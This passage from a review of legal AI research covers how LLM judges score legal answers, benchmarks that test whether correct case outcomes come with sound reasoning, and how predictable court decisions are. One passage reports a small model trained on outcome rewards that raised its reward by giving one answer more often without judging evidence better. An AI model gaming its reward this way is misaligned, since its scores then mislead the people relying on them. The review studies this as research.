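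Average scores can hide disagreements about the law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners scored one answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but never named the decisive provision. One examiner thought this deserved only minimal credit, while another considered the provision implicit in the reasoning. Three model graders gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a middling score. Nagl reports that when the study tested 26 model graders on a point the grading rules left open, most agreed with the majority and none took the minority's defensible view.

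Model graders can also miss errors serious enough to fail an answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, language models wrote three judgments for an exam that qualifies people to sit on the public-procurement appeals board. The examiners failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

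Model graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, reports that its model grader wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were right but not specific enough. Two of the researchers, rather than independent lawyers, provided the human ratings, using official answers. Still, the results suggest that researchers need to measure a grader's bias on their own task before they can correct for it.

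Another option is to drop rubrics and ask which of two answers is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked practising attorneys to assess the answers by comparison and by rubric. The ranking from the attorneys' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from their rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring. Model graders showed the same pattern.

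The result from Yang and colleagues is the best evidence against rubrics, but the gap is smaller for individual judgments. Attorneys chose the better answer in 67% of single comparisons, against 54% with rubric scores, and the ranking became accurate only after many comparisons were combined. The researchers also used different prompts to produce better and worse answers, which may have changed every aspect of an answer at once, while real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another. For a benchmark of legal reasoning, the main drawback of comparing answers is that the better of the two can still be legally wrong.

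### Which parts of a judgment a grader can score

The charge, prison term, sums of money and overall result are the easiest parts of a judgment to score, because a program can compare them with the court's once a model has extracted them. Qwen3-Plus made few extraction mistakes. Model graders also seem fairly reliable at matching non-monetary orders and disputed issues. The ChJGBench samples are small, but a kappa above 0.8 would be good agreement even between two people.

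References to statutes are easy to compare but harder to score fairly. ChJGBench gives credit only for the articles that the court cited. The score is reliable in the sense that it is repeatable, but it doesn't fully measure whether the model got the law right, because a model that relied on another suitable article would lose points.

Reasons are even harder to score. Current graders can detect fairly well whether a model made the same points as the court, especially with a detailed rubric. This is enough to compare models over hundreds of cases, if researchers check the grader's scores against those of several lawyers on answers like those in the benchmark. But as the Polish judgments show, graders can't yet reliably determine whether the reasoning in a particular case is sound.

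The main gap in the evidence is how well automatic graders score good arguments that differ from the court's. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternative solutions or on conclusions that follow from an earlier mistake. He proposes testing graders on altered versions of the same answer. A paraphrase should get the same score, padding should not raise it, and removing the decisive reason should lower it. In the deposit case, an answer that relied on the photograph should score as high as one that relied on the deadline. These tests would take little effort to run because researchers already know how the score should change.

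Decisions that the law leaves to the judge still mostly can't be scored reliably. LEGIT excludes criminal sentences and cases about damages or shares of fault for this reason. ChJGBench does score prison terms, by how far they are from the court's. If the law allows anything from six months to two years and the court chose twelve months, a model that proposes eighteen months scores 67%. The score doesn't show whether eighteen months would have been just as lawful.

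## Whether correct outcomes come with correct reasoning

Lawyers and model graders both struggle to judge whether a single written argument is sound. Some researchers have therefore built tests to detect models that only imitate courts. They score the steps before the outcome, insert an error into a judgment, change a decisive fact, or add kinds of cases that the usual benchmarks leave out.

### Convincing reasons with the wrong articles

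*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits Chinese civil cases into four stages that follow a judge's work. In the first stage, the model names the cause of action (the legal category of the claim), and in the second, it names the disputed issues. In the third, it picks out the relevant facts, names the statutes and specific articles that apply, and writes the reasons. In the fourth, it works out the sums due, gives the result and names the court that would hear an appeal. This produces nine scores. The main test uses 1,000 traffic-accident cases from 2024 or later.

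In the first run, each stage started from the court's answers to the earlier stages, so an early mistake couldn't affect later scores. These are the results of six of the ten models on the 394 simplest cases. The scores for statutes and articles are F1, and those for the reasons and the result measure how close the model's text is in meaning to the court's.

| Model | Statutes | Articles | Written reasons | Result |
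|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 53.5% | 91.9% | 69.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 60.7% | 42.7% | 93.0% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 35.5% | 92.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 60.2% | 33.6% | 92.4% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.2% | 8.3% | 91.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 5.1% | 92.3% | 60.4% |

All the models did worse at identifying the applicable articles than the applicable statutes, often naming the right law but not the right part of it. The score for written reasons hardly reflects this weakness. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named the right articles, yet its reasons scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

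As a second check, annotators with legal training listed the terms that the reasons should contain, and the ten models used only 9% to 29% of them. This measure is probably too strict because it doesn't count correct paraphrases. But the gap between 92% and 29% is so large that the first measure must be too lenient, the second too strict, or both.

Result scores also seem largely unrelated to article scores. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro predicted the result about equally well, and on complex cases Gemini's article score fell to 22.3% while its result score rose to 73.8%. However, the models had read the court's reasons before they gave the result, so they didn't need to know the articles. These figures therefore can't show that a model reaches the right result from the wrong law when it doesn't have the court's reasons.

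Some of the low scores reflect trouble with the format of a judgment rather than a lack of legal knowledge. When Chen and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the result scores of all ten models rose by between 1 and 45 points on a sample of 100 cases. The article scores rose by at most 10 points, and those of three models fell by more than 10. An example can show a model what a judgment should look like, but it seems to teach it little about which articles apply.

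Models show similar weaknesses when they write the reasoning sections of US court decisions. In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) found invalid arguments in more than 60% of frontier models' outputs and irrelevant citations in more than 53%. These are percentages of outputs, not of arguments, so an opinion with one invalid argument among ten sound ones counts as flawed, even though its other arguments may support the result it reaches.

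### When each stage uses the model's own answers

In a second run of JurisBench, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct had to rely on their own earlier answers, and a score of zero at any stage ended the case. Chen and colleagues multiplied the nine scores to measure success over the whole process. Gemini scored 7.2% and Qwen3 5.1%. The paper attributes these results to errors that build up from stage to stage.

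The first run doesn't support that explanation very well. When the models were given the court's answers at every stage, the same product was 7.9% for Gemini and 5.0% for Qwen3, so it hardly changed when they used their own answers. Multiplying nine scores gives a low number even if no error carries over. For example, the product of nine scores of 75% is 7.5%.

The second run may still understate the harm from early errors, because its averages leave out the cases that had already ended. About half of Gemini's first failures (50.6%) were on the disputed issues, while Qwen3 most often failed first at picking out the relevant facts (37.4%). Finding the right articles was the models' weakest skill, but it accounted for only 1.6% of first failures for Gemini and 7.2% for Qwen3, because a single correct article was enough to avoid a zero. To measure how much a wrong early answer harms later ones,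 researchers would have to compare the same cases, stage by stage, in both runs.

### Finding the error in a judgment

Ordinary benchmarks treat the court's judgment as correct. In AR-BENCH, a set of 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments from Li and colleagues, the judgment may be wrong. The model is given the facts, reasons and orders, and must determine whether they contain a legal error. If they do, it must identify whether the error concerns the charge, the prison term or the fine, and then correct it.

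Outcome matching can't test whether a model's reasoning is correct, because it counts agreement with a mistaken court as a success. It also can't show whether a model can spot a sentence above the legal maximum, as a reviewer must.

The researchers inserted six kinds of error into judgments: swapping a charge for a similar one, leaving out a charge, moving a sentence outside the legal range, ignoring a mitigating or aggravating fact, setting a fine outside a fixed limit, and setting a fine outside a proportional limit. In one case, a man took a deposit for land he had no right to sell and borrowed money against someone else's land certificate. The court convicted him of contract fraud, sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. The altered judgment changes the conviction to ordinary fraud, adds three months to the prison term and raises the fine to 80,000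 yuan.

The published precision and recall figures imply that about 80% of the judgments belong to one class, presumably those without an error. A program that always chose that class would score about 80% on accuracy and 44% on macro-F1. Qwen3-Max (92.0% accuracy) and GPT-5.1 (86.4%) beat this baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat didn't beat it on accuracy (78.9%) but did on macro-F1 (73.3%). Identifying an error was also easier than correcting it. Qwen3-Max identified the type of error 94.8% of the time but corrected only 74.1% of the charges.

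The method of inserting errors may have made them easier to find. For a wrong charge, the researchers copied the reasons and penalties from a similar case. The altered fraud judgment cites Article 25 of China's Criminal Law, on joint crimes, although the published facts describe no accomplice. A model could notice that mismatch without knowing how fraud differs from contract fraud. Qwen3-Max did detect errors better when it saw the faulty reasons (94.6%) than when it saw only the facts and the faulty orders (91.8%). Real errors that an appeal court later corrected would be a better test.

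Li and colleagues write that people do far better than current models, but on a sample of 150 judgments this was true only of correcting errors, not of detecting them. People had a macro-F1 of 70.1% on correction and Qwen3-Max had 53.8%, while on detection they scored 49.5% and 48.5%. Detection scores so close to 50% could mean that every judgment in the sample contained an error, because macro-F1 can't exceed 50% when one of the two classes is missing. In that case, both people and the model would have found nearly all the errors.

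### Defendants who should not be convicted

If every defendant in a dataset is guilty, a model can predict charges accurately without assessing guilt. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. Two studies add the missing not-guilty cases in different ways.

*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended three Chinese datasets with altered cases in which the defendant should be acquitted. The resulting benchmark, LJPIV, has equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants. For example, illegal logging is a crime only if someone fells at least 10 cubic metres of trees, so a language model changed the amount in one case to 3 cubic metres. In other cases, it added self-defence or made the defendant too young to be responsible. LJPIV therefore tests whether a model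 responds to a change in one legally decisive fact. Five annotators checked samples of the altered cases over five rounds.

DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model trained partly on 27,000 judgment-prediction examples, named the right charge for 61.1% of the guilty defendants but acquitted none of the innocent ones. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only the 61.1%. The model's accuracy over both groups was 30.5%, compared with 50% for always acquitting.

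All the models in that study had been released by 2024, so the result may not apply to newer ones. It still shows how completely a sample of convictions can hide a model's failure to acquit. Some of LJPIV's labels are also doubtful. It treats blindness as a ground for acquittal, but Chinese law only allows a court to reduce or waive a blind defendant's punishment. The test would be stronger if a model got credit only when it judged both versions of a case correctly, for example by convicting the logger who felled 12 cubic metres and acquitting the one who felled 3.

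Lu and colleagues use real cases instead. They collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors, who can charge a suspect or drop the case for one of three reasons: the evidence is too weak, the suspect isn't criminally liable, or the crime doesn't call for punishment. Legal experts removed phrases that revealed the decision, but they also added details where the facts were too brief to support it. The table shows how five recent models did on these decisions and on charges from CAIL2018, where every defendant was convicted. The first two columns give macro-F1, and the others give F1 for each reason to drop a case.

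| Model | Charges (CAIL2018) | Prosecutors' decisions | Weak evidence | No liability | No punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 72.2% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 82.4% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.0% | 64.1% | 66.7% | 58.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4% | 60.6% | 72.1% | 35.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 54.0% | 62.5% | 30.2% | 31.9% |

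Every model scored 12 to 18 points lower on the prosecutors' decisions than on charges, even though it had only four options instead of about 200. The two tasks differ in too many ways for the drop to measure reasoning. The scores for each reason are more informative, and they are lowest where the model has to decide that the law doesn't apply or that punishment would serve no purpose.

In one case, a village official had falsified records to obtain 47,550 yuan in compensation for land use. The prosecutors decided that the work involved didn't count as a state function, so the threshold for a crime was 60,000 yuan and there was no crime. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the facts right but recommended prosecution because of a single legal error. It treated the suspect as a state official, for whom embezzlement becomes a crime at 30,000 yuan.

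Disagreement about waiving punishment is weaker evidence of bad reasoning. A driver who had caused a fatal accident turned himself in, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini treated these mitigating facts as reasons for a lighter sentence, whereas the prosecutors dropped the case. Another prosecutor might reasonably have agreed with the model.

A single overall score would have hidden most of this. The class scores imply that prosecutors charged the suspect in roughly 81% to 90% of the cases, so always answering "prosecute" would be right about that often. The five models' micro-F1 was between 80% and 87%, no clear improvement over that baseline. Their macro-F1 was much higher than the roughly 23% that always answering "prosecute" would score.

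Training on outcomes can make the problem worse. LawLLM-7B, a later model from the DISC-LawLLM team, had a macro-F1 of 21.0% on the prosecutors' decisions, about half the 41.6% that Lu and colleagues reported for a general model. Its accuracy at detecting errors on AR-BENCH was only 26.3%.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for the right decision in the right format. When cases with weak evidence made up 55% of the training set, the model identified 91% of such cases in the test set, up from 24%. But only 8% of its "weak evidence" answers were right, down from 64%. Part of this drop was to be expected, because such cases were far rarer in the test set than in training. Still, the model's reward kept rising during training because it gave one answer more often, without getting better at judging evidence.

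### Pressure that should not matter

A sound decision should change when a decisive fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, tested the second requirement with 10,000 Chinese labour disputes. Five models first set the amount the employer had to pay under a prompt telling them to follow labour law. They then set it again, this time given statistics on social media comments about labour issues, such as the number of comments and the share that were negative. The statistics came from about 310,000 comments on Douyin, a Chinese video platform, and had no legal bearing on any of the cases.

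The table shows how far the average award was above the court's.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 165% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

If a court awarded 50,000 yuan, these averages would mean an increase from about 92,600 to 193,700 yuan for the legal model farui-plus, but only from 69,800 to 73,800 yuan for DeepSeek V2.5.

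All five averages rose, which suggests that public opinion pushed awards up, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The averages are sensitive to extreme cases. If a court awarded 1,000 yuan and a model awarded 1 million, that one case would add about 10 percentage points to the average over 10,000 cases. With public opinion in the prompt, farui-plus's average deviation rose from 37% to 1,568% for workers in elementary occupations but fell from 416% to 66% for service and sales workers. Overpayments and underpayments can also cancel out. A model that awarded double the right sum in half the cases and nothing in the rest would have an average deviation of zero.

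The statistics also replaced the original judicial context in the prompt instead of being added to it, so some of the change may come from the missing legal instructions. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which leading models gave different answers to identical legal questions, so some awards might have changed even with the same prompt. A fairer test would keep the legal instructions, add equally long statistics on an unrelated subject as a control, and report the median change. It would also count how often the winner changes, since this study measured only amounts. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

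### Where better reasoning improved outcomes

Most of the evidence so far shows mismatches between outcomes and reasons. But the two are related, because better reasoning steps often produce better outcomes. LegalReasoner's accuracy fell by almost 11 points without its stepwise reasoning, and training on LEGIT's issue scores produced more correct orders than training on the orders alone.

Zhang and colleagues found the same on LJPIV. They had models answer three questions in order: what the charge would be, whether the defendant acted in self-defence or out of necessity, and whether age or illness removed responsibility. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B from 29.8% to 50.7% without any training. When they fine-tuned the model, the three questions raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 87.0%, and from 58.2% to 68.0% on a dataset it hadn't trained on.

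These gains call for caution because 50.7% is no better than the result of always acquitting. The second and third questions also point to the kinds of facts that Zhang and colleagues had inserted. The models could evidently identify self-defence when asked about it, but often didn't account for it otherwise. This is a failure of reasoning rather than knowledge, and a simple checklist can partly fix it.

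Some reasoning before answering also helped on the prosecutors' decisions. Lu and colleagues varied how much five models could reason, using 100 cases split evenly between the four decisions. For the four models that could also answer without reasoning, the smallest amount raised macro-F1 by 1 to 8 points. Further increases gave mixed results, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 64% to 41% at its highest setting.

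A model may fail to use the disputed issues in a case even when it is told what they are. *To Judge or Not to Judge* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on 1,000 Chinese civil cases, even with step-by-step prompts or fine-tuning. The models' judgments improved when a workflow led them through the issues as a judge would.

Newer models seem to be narrowing the gap. In JurisBench, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, had article scores below 10%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, scored 53.5%. Progress is uneven, though, and Grok 4, also from 2025, scored only 22.4%. On the evenly split sample of prosecutors' decisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a macro-F1 of 81% when its prompt included one example of each decision. A model that always convicted, as DISC-LawLLM did, would score 10% on that sample.

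The best evidence in favour of accuracy is that the seven models Lu and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on charges as on the prosecutors' decisions. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the orders would match by chance about once in 5,000 times. Accuracy on convicted defendants was therefore a good guide to which model would handle the harder cases best, though not to how well it would handle them. But all seven were general-purpose models, and the results for LawLLM-7B suggest that accuracy can stop being a good guide when developers train a model specifically to predict outcomes.

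### When accuracy would be evidence of reasoning

Separate averages for outcomes and reasons can't show whether correct outcomes come with sound reasons. A benchmark would have to report how often the reasons are sound when the predicted outcome is right, and how often they are sound when it is wrong. In this hypothetical example, two models each predict the right outcome in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Right outcome, sound reasons | Right outcome, unsound reasons | Wrong outcome, sound reasons | Wrong outcome, unsound reasons |
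|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If a model's reasons are sound in 90% of the cases it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong, a correct outcome is good evidence of sound reasoning. If its reasons are sound half the time in both groups, a correct outcome is no evidence of sound reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* takes a step towards measuring these rates by having people and models assess the reasons GPT 5.4 gives for its forecasts, but the study is small.

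Even Model A might reach an answer in some other way and then write good reasons for it. Researchers can test this by altering cases. A model that is right in 80% of ordinary cases should also get both versions right in close to 80% of pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as the amount of timber or the date of a landlord's letter. Irrelevant changes, such as angry comments online, should alter its answer no more often than asking again does. Researchers can also replace one of the model's own intermediate findings with its opposite. If that finding is decisive, the outcome should change.

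The sample must also include every outcome the law allows, including acquittals, dropped charges and partial wins, and the model must be much more accurate than the constant-answer baseline for each type of case. If a model met all these conditions in several areas of law, its accuracy on new cases of the same kinds would be reasonable evidence that it reasons well about them. Lawyers would then need to check only a sample of its reasons. They would have to repeat the tests after any further training on outcomes, because a model can get better at predicting convictions while losing the ability to recognise an innocent defendant.

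## How predictable court outcomes are before the decision

Even a model that reasons soundly about the law will make some wrong forecasts, because witnesses change their accounts, evidence turns up late and judges differ. Whether an accuracy of 80% is poor or excellent depends on whether the best possible forecaster could reach 95% or only 82%. Nobody knows this upper limit for any court, but some studies show how accurate forecasters have been with the material available before a decision.

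### 102,721 American civil cases

Lera and colleagues sampled cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the federal and state courts of 12 US states. The sample contains 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing, their model estimates the probability of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using only documents that predate the outcome.

A language model first answers a fixed set of questions about each filing, such as who the parties are and whether a motion is pending. The system then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar earlier cases and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. A set of decision trees uses these win rates and other details, 98 features in all, to produce the three probabilities. The five most influential features were all win rates in similar cases, so the system judges a new claim roughly as an experienced lawyer would.

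Of about 140,000 forecasts in the test set, 61% were correct. Always forecasting settlement would have been correct 45% of the time. The model's forecasts of a plaintiff win were right 77% of the time (precision), but they covered only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs won (recall). For settlement, precision was 57% and recall was 84%. For plaintiff losses, precision was also higher than recall, and the F1 was 53%, the same as for wins. These figures imply that the model forecast settlement for about two thirds of the filings and that its other forecasts were right roughly 70% of the time.

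The model was far more accurate when it gave an outcome a high probability. Its predictions of a plaintiff win were right 97% of the time when it put the probability above 90%, and its predictions of a loss at that level were right 95% of the time. But only about one filing in 20 got such a forecast. Predictions in the middle of the range were right about half the time.

The 61% is an average over filings, so a lawsuit with 50 filings counts ten times as much as one with five. Long cases were harder to predict, so accuracy might be higher if every case counted once. But the record can include rulings on earlier motions, so some of the confident forecasts may come after a judge has decided most of the dispute. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on cases from some states and tested it on cases from others.

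Mislabeled outcomes are a bigger problem. Many settlements are private and appear in court records only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as plaintiff losses. They recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two thirds settled. A correct forecast of a settlement is therefore scored as wrong if the records show only a dismissal. Some forecasts of a plaintiff loss may also be scored as correct even though the plaintiff received money.

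### Harder cases and longer records

To compare types of case, the researchers used entropy, which measures how widely a forecast spreads its probability. It is 0 when one outcome gets all the probability and about 1.10 when the three outcomes are equally likely. Forecasts were most certain for torts, which are civil wrongs such as causing an injury, and least certain for property, intellectual property and business disputes. Contract and employment cases fell in between. State cases were more predictable than federal ones, and cases with companies on either side were harder to predict than those between individuals.

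These comparisons measure how certain the model is in each area, not how accurate it is. They show real differences in predictability only if the model's probabilities are about equally reliable for torts and patents.

Forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. Among cases of the same length, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. The overall average rose from about 0.77 for the earliest filings to 0.88 for the latest because only long cases have late filings, and those cases were already hard to predict when they began.

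More detailed information also helped least in the most uncertain cases, where the parties would need it most. A simpler model that used only basic facts about the case and its procedure was right 58% of the time. Adding the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. The gain was up to nine percentage points in fairly clear cases and zero in the most uncertain ones.

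### What a probability is worth to a litigant

If a model is well calibrated, outcomes that it gives a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the error of each probability:

- Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't.

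Suppose three models each forecast that 200 plaintiffs will win $100,000 apiece, and each model is right in 160 cases. Every defendant offers $75,000 to settle, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $10,000. Each plaintiff trusts the model and chooses to settle or go to trial, whichever looks better.

| Model | Stated chance of winning | Accuracy | Brier score | Plaintiffs' average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
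| A | 80% for everyone | 80% | 0.160 | $75,000 |
| B | 99% for everyone | 80% | 0.196 | $70,000 |
| C | 95% for half (95 of 100 win), 65% for half (65 of 100 win) | 80% | 0.138 | $80,000 |

Plaintiffs who use Model A expect $70,000 from a trial, so they settle. Those who use Model B expect $89,000 and refuse the settlement offer, but they average $70,000 at trial. With Model C, plaintiffs with strong cases go to trial, where they average $85,000, and the others settle. Models A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C is more useful because it separates strong cases from weak ones.

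*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports these measures for forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions. The model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested on the 2024 term. It uses information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument to estimate the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Simulations then combine the justices' probabilities into one for the case.

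The stated probabilities for votes were off by about six percentage points on average, which is fairly good calibration. The Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the 0.17 with 0.35 for an overconfident baseline, a program that is always 100% sure of a reversal. The court reversed in 73% of the test cases, and a program that gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would score about 0.20. The model beats that baseline too, but by much less.

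### People and models on the same cases

Comparing a model with human forecasters is the most direct way to tell whether its score is good. In *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022), legal experts read the complaints in US class actions, where one person sues on behalf of many, and predicted who would win. They were right 53% of the time. Longformer, a text encoder given only the first 2,048 tokens of each complaint, reached 63% and was better calibrated. Always answering "lose" would have scored 51% on the full dataset.

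The experts' low score is weaker evidence about lawyers' ability than it seems, because 99% of the "wins" in the dataset are settlements and 83% of the "losses" are dismissals that nobody contested. The experts therefore mostly had to guess from the complaint whether a company would pay or the plaintiff would drop the case. Some of the dismissals may also be private settlements, as in the larger civil study. Someone who assessed legal merit perfectly could still score badly against these labels.

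That result is from 2022, and the model is several generations old. Most newer comparisons cover the Supreme Court, whose decisions thousands of amateurs and professionals also forecast. This table gives the share of cases each forecaster got right in the 2024 term, as Stiglitz reports it.

| Forecaster | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 73% |
| Two older algorithms, retrained | 72–75% |
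| The crowd on FantasySCOTUS, a prediction league | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model without the oral argument | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model with the oral argument | 82% |

The model's 82% is 46 of 56 cases, only five more than always answering "reverse" would get right and about three more than the crowd got right. Differences this small could easily be chance. The crowd predicted individual votes more accurately, at about 80% against the model's 74%. But people could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling, while the model's forecasts became final after the oral argument.

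There is also some risk of leakage, because frontier language models extracted the information from the case documents. If any of these models had learned the outcomes of the 2024 cases, the information it extracted could have reflected those outcomes. Stiglitz has since posted forecasts of the 2025 term online while the cases were pending, which is a safer test.

The best individual players did better than the crowd's average. The founder of FantasySCOTUS writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that these players predicted up to 85% of cases correctly. He thinks the court has become more predictable because new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. If so, the same score is less impressive now than it was ten years ago.

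General-purpose models can also forecast cases from a prompt. Stiglitz cites a study in which several of them got 76% to 82% of the 2023 term's cases right, slightly below the crowd. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all since superseded, on every case argued in the 2025 term. It concluded that the usual metrics overstated the models' ability. The models got much of their accuracy on individual justices by predicting the court's usual ideological line-up, and they predicted too many splits along those lines. In politically charged cases, the court often ruled on narrow technical grounds instead. A program that always predicts the usual line-up would therefore be a fairer baseline for votes than one that always predicts a reversal.

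Human scores also depend heavily on what people are given to read. Experts did far better on Indian judgments with only the decision removed than on short summaries of UK tribunal cases, so neither result shows a general limit on how well lawyers can predict outcomes.

### Why judged cases are not typical

Most disputes never reach a judgment, and those that do are not a random sample. In 1984, Priest and Klein argued that parties go to trial when they disagree enough about who will win. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $10,000. The two sides can settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. In a clear case both sides should make similar estimates and settle, so the cases left for the courts to decide are the close ones.

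A forecaster's accuracy can be considerably lower on cases that reach a decision if clear disputes settle more often than close ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 800 are clear and 200 are close. A lawyer predicts the clear ones with 95% accuracy and the close ones with 60%, or 88% overall. If 90% of the clear disputes settle but only 30% of the close ones do, the courts decide 80 clear and 140 close cases, and the lawyer's accuracy on those cases is 73%.

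Stiglitz tests the theory with predicted probabilities instead of results. A court that reverses half the time could be hearing only close cases, or an equal mix of sure wins and sure losses. The model's forecasts support the first explanation, since they cluster somewhat above 50%, with few near 0% or 100%. Stiglitz thinks they tilt towards reversal because the justices choose their cases and prefer those they think the lower court got wrong.

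But a model with little predictive power would produce the same pattern. If it gave every case a probability near the average, it would be well calibrated and would identify no cases as sure to lose, even if a better forecaster could identify many. The forecasts are consistent with Priest and Klein's theory but are not strong evidence for it.

The civil cases only partly fit the theory. Lera and colleagues found that about a quarter of the filings with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least certain. This is partly because of how they measured uncertainty, since a near-certain forecast was usually a forecast of a win or a loss. Some clear cases may also go unsettled because a defendant with no defence never responds, and the court then rules for the plaintiff by default.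 A benchmark built from such judgments could be easier to predict than ordinary legal disputes, while one built from a supreme court's docket is probably harder.

### How much depends on the judge

If two judges would decide the same case differently, the facts alone can't determine the outcome. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, looked for such differences between judges in 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't set their weights. Zambrano trained one model on each of 13 judges' rulings and a general model on the other judges' rulings. The models predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

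According to the study's abstract, the single-judge models were consistently more accurate, with a best F1 of 92.9% against 82.6% for the general model. But in one run with random forests, four of the 13 single-judge models did worse than the general model, and in another run two did. Their test sets contained only 62 to 165 rulings. Each model was also tested on different cases, so a high score could mean that a judge's cases were easier to predict, not that the judge had a distinctive approach.

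Other choices may have raised all the scores. A case can involve several children, and each test set is almost exactly a fifth of a judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child rather than by family. A model could then have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, which often has the same result. The inputs also include whether each parent was fit to care for the child. A language model extracted this from the judgments, so it may reflect the judge's conclusion.

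Zambrano also reports that what a model learned from one judge did not transfer to others, and cites further evidence that judges matter. A classifier given only the judges' surnames predicted European Court of Human Rights outcomes with 65% accuracy. In a study of asylum cases, outcomes for minors were 20% better with three judges who granted asylum unusually often than with three who rarely did. Those six judges were chosen because they were extreme, so the gap between two typical judges is surely smaller.

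In the American civil cases, by contrast, the identities of judges and law firms added little to the predictions once the model had the record and the outcomes of similar cases. That information may already reflect their influence. How much the judge matters probably also varies with the area of law, and Zambrano deliberately chose one that gives judges a lot of freedom.

A benchmark with one correct answer per case does not show such disagreement. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and its judges would all agree in 70 of 100 cases and split 60 to 40 in the other 30. A forecaster who knows how the judges would split in each case, but not which judge will hear it, can expect to get 70 + 18 = 88 right. A model that scores 86% is then only two points below the limit, although it gets about one case in seven wrong. Naming the judge in the input could raise the limit, but France makes it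 a crime to use judges' names to predict their decisions.

For the 30 divided cases, the best answer is a probability of 60%. Benchmark builders could reward that answer by using the Brier score instead of accuracy, even with only one ruling per case.

### Three causes of a wrong forecast

A forecast can be wrong because the model lacked information, because it used the information it had poorly, or because the law allowed either result. Better documents help with the first problem and better models with the second, but neither helps with the third.

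Researchers can test whether a model lacks useful information by adding some and checking whether its predictions improve. Adding the oral argument raised the number of cases Stiglitz's model got right from 40 to 46 out of 56. Always answering "reverse" would have gotten 41 right. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the model's original errors came from not knowing what the justices had asked.

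Researchers can detect model error by giving another model the same input. In the civil study, the main model was right 61% of the time, a simple linear model 58% and a random forest 63%, so some of the main model's mistakes were avoidable. The similar scores don't prove that 63% is close to the limit, because all three models used the same 98 features. A current language model that read the filings directly might do better. Poor calibration is another sign of model error, as when a model assigns 90% probability to predictions that are right only 60% of the time.

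The remaining 39% could be due to legal indeterminacy or to information missing from the record, such as a weak witness or a private offer. Lera and colleagues write that their data can't separate the two. Their 61% is therefore a minimum for how predictable these cases are, and it doesn't show that the law leaves the rest open.

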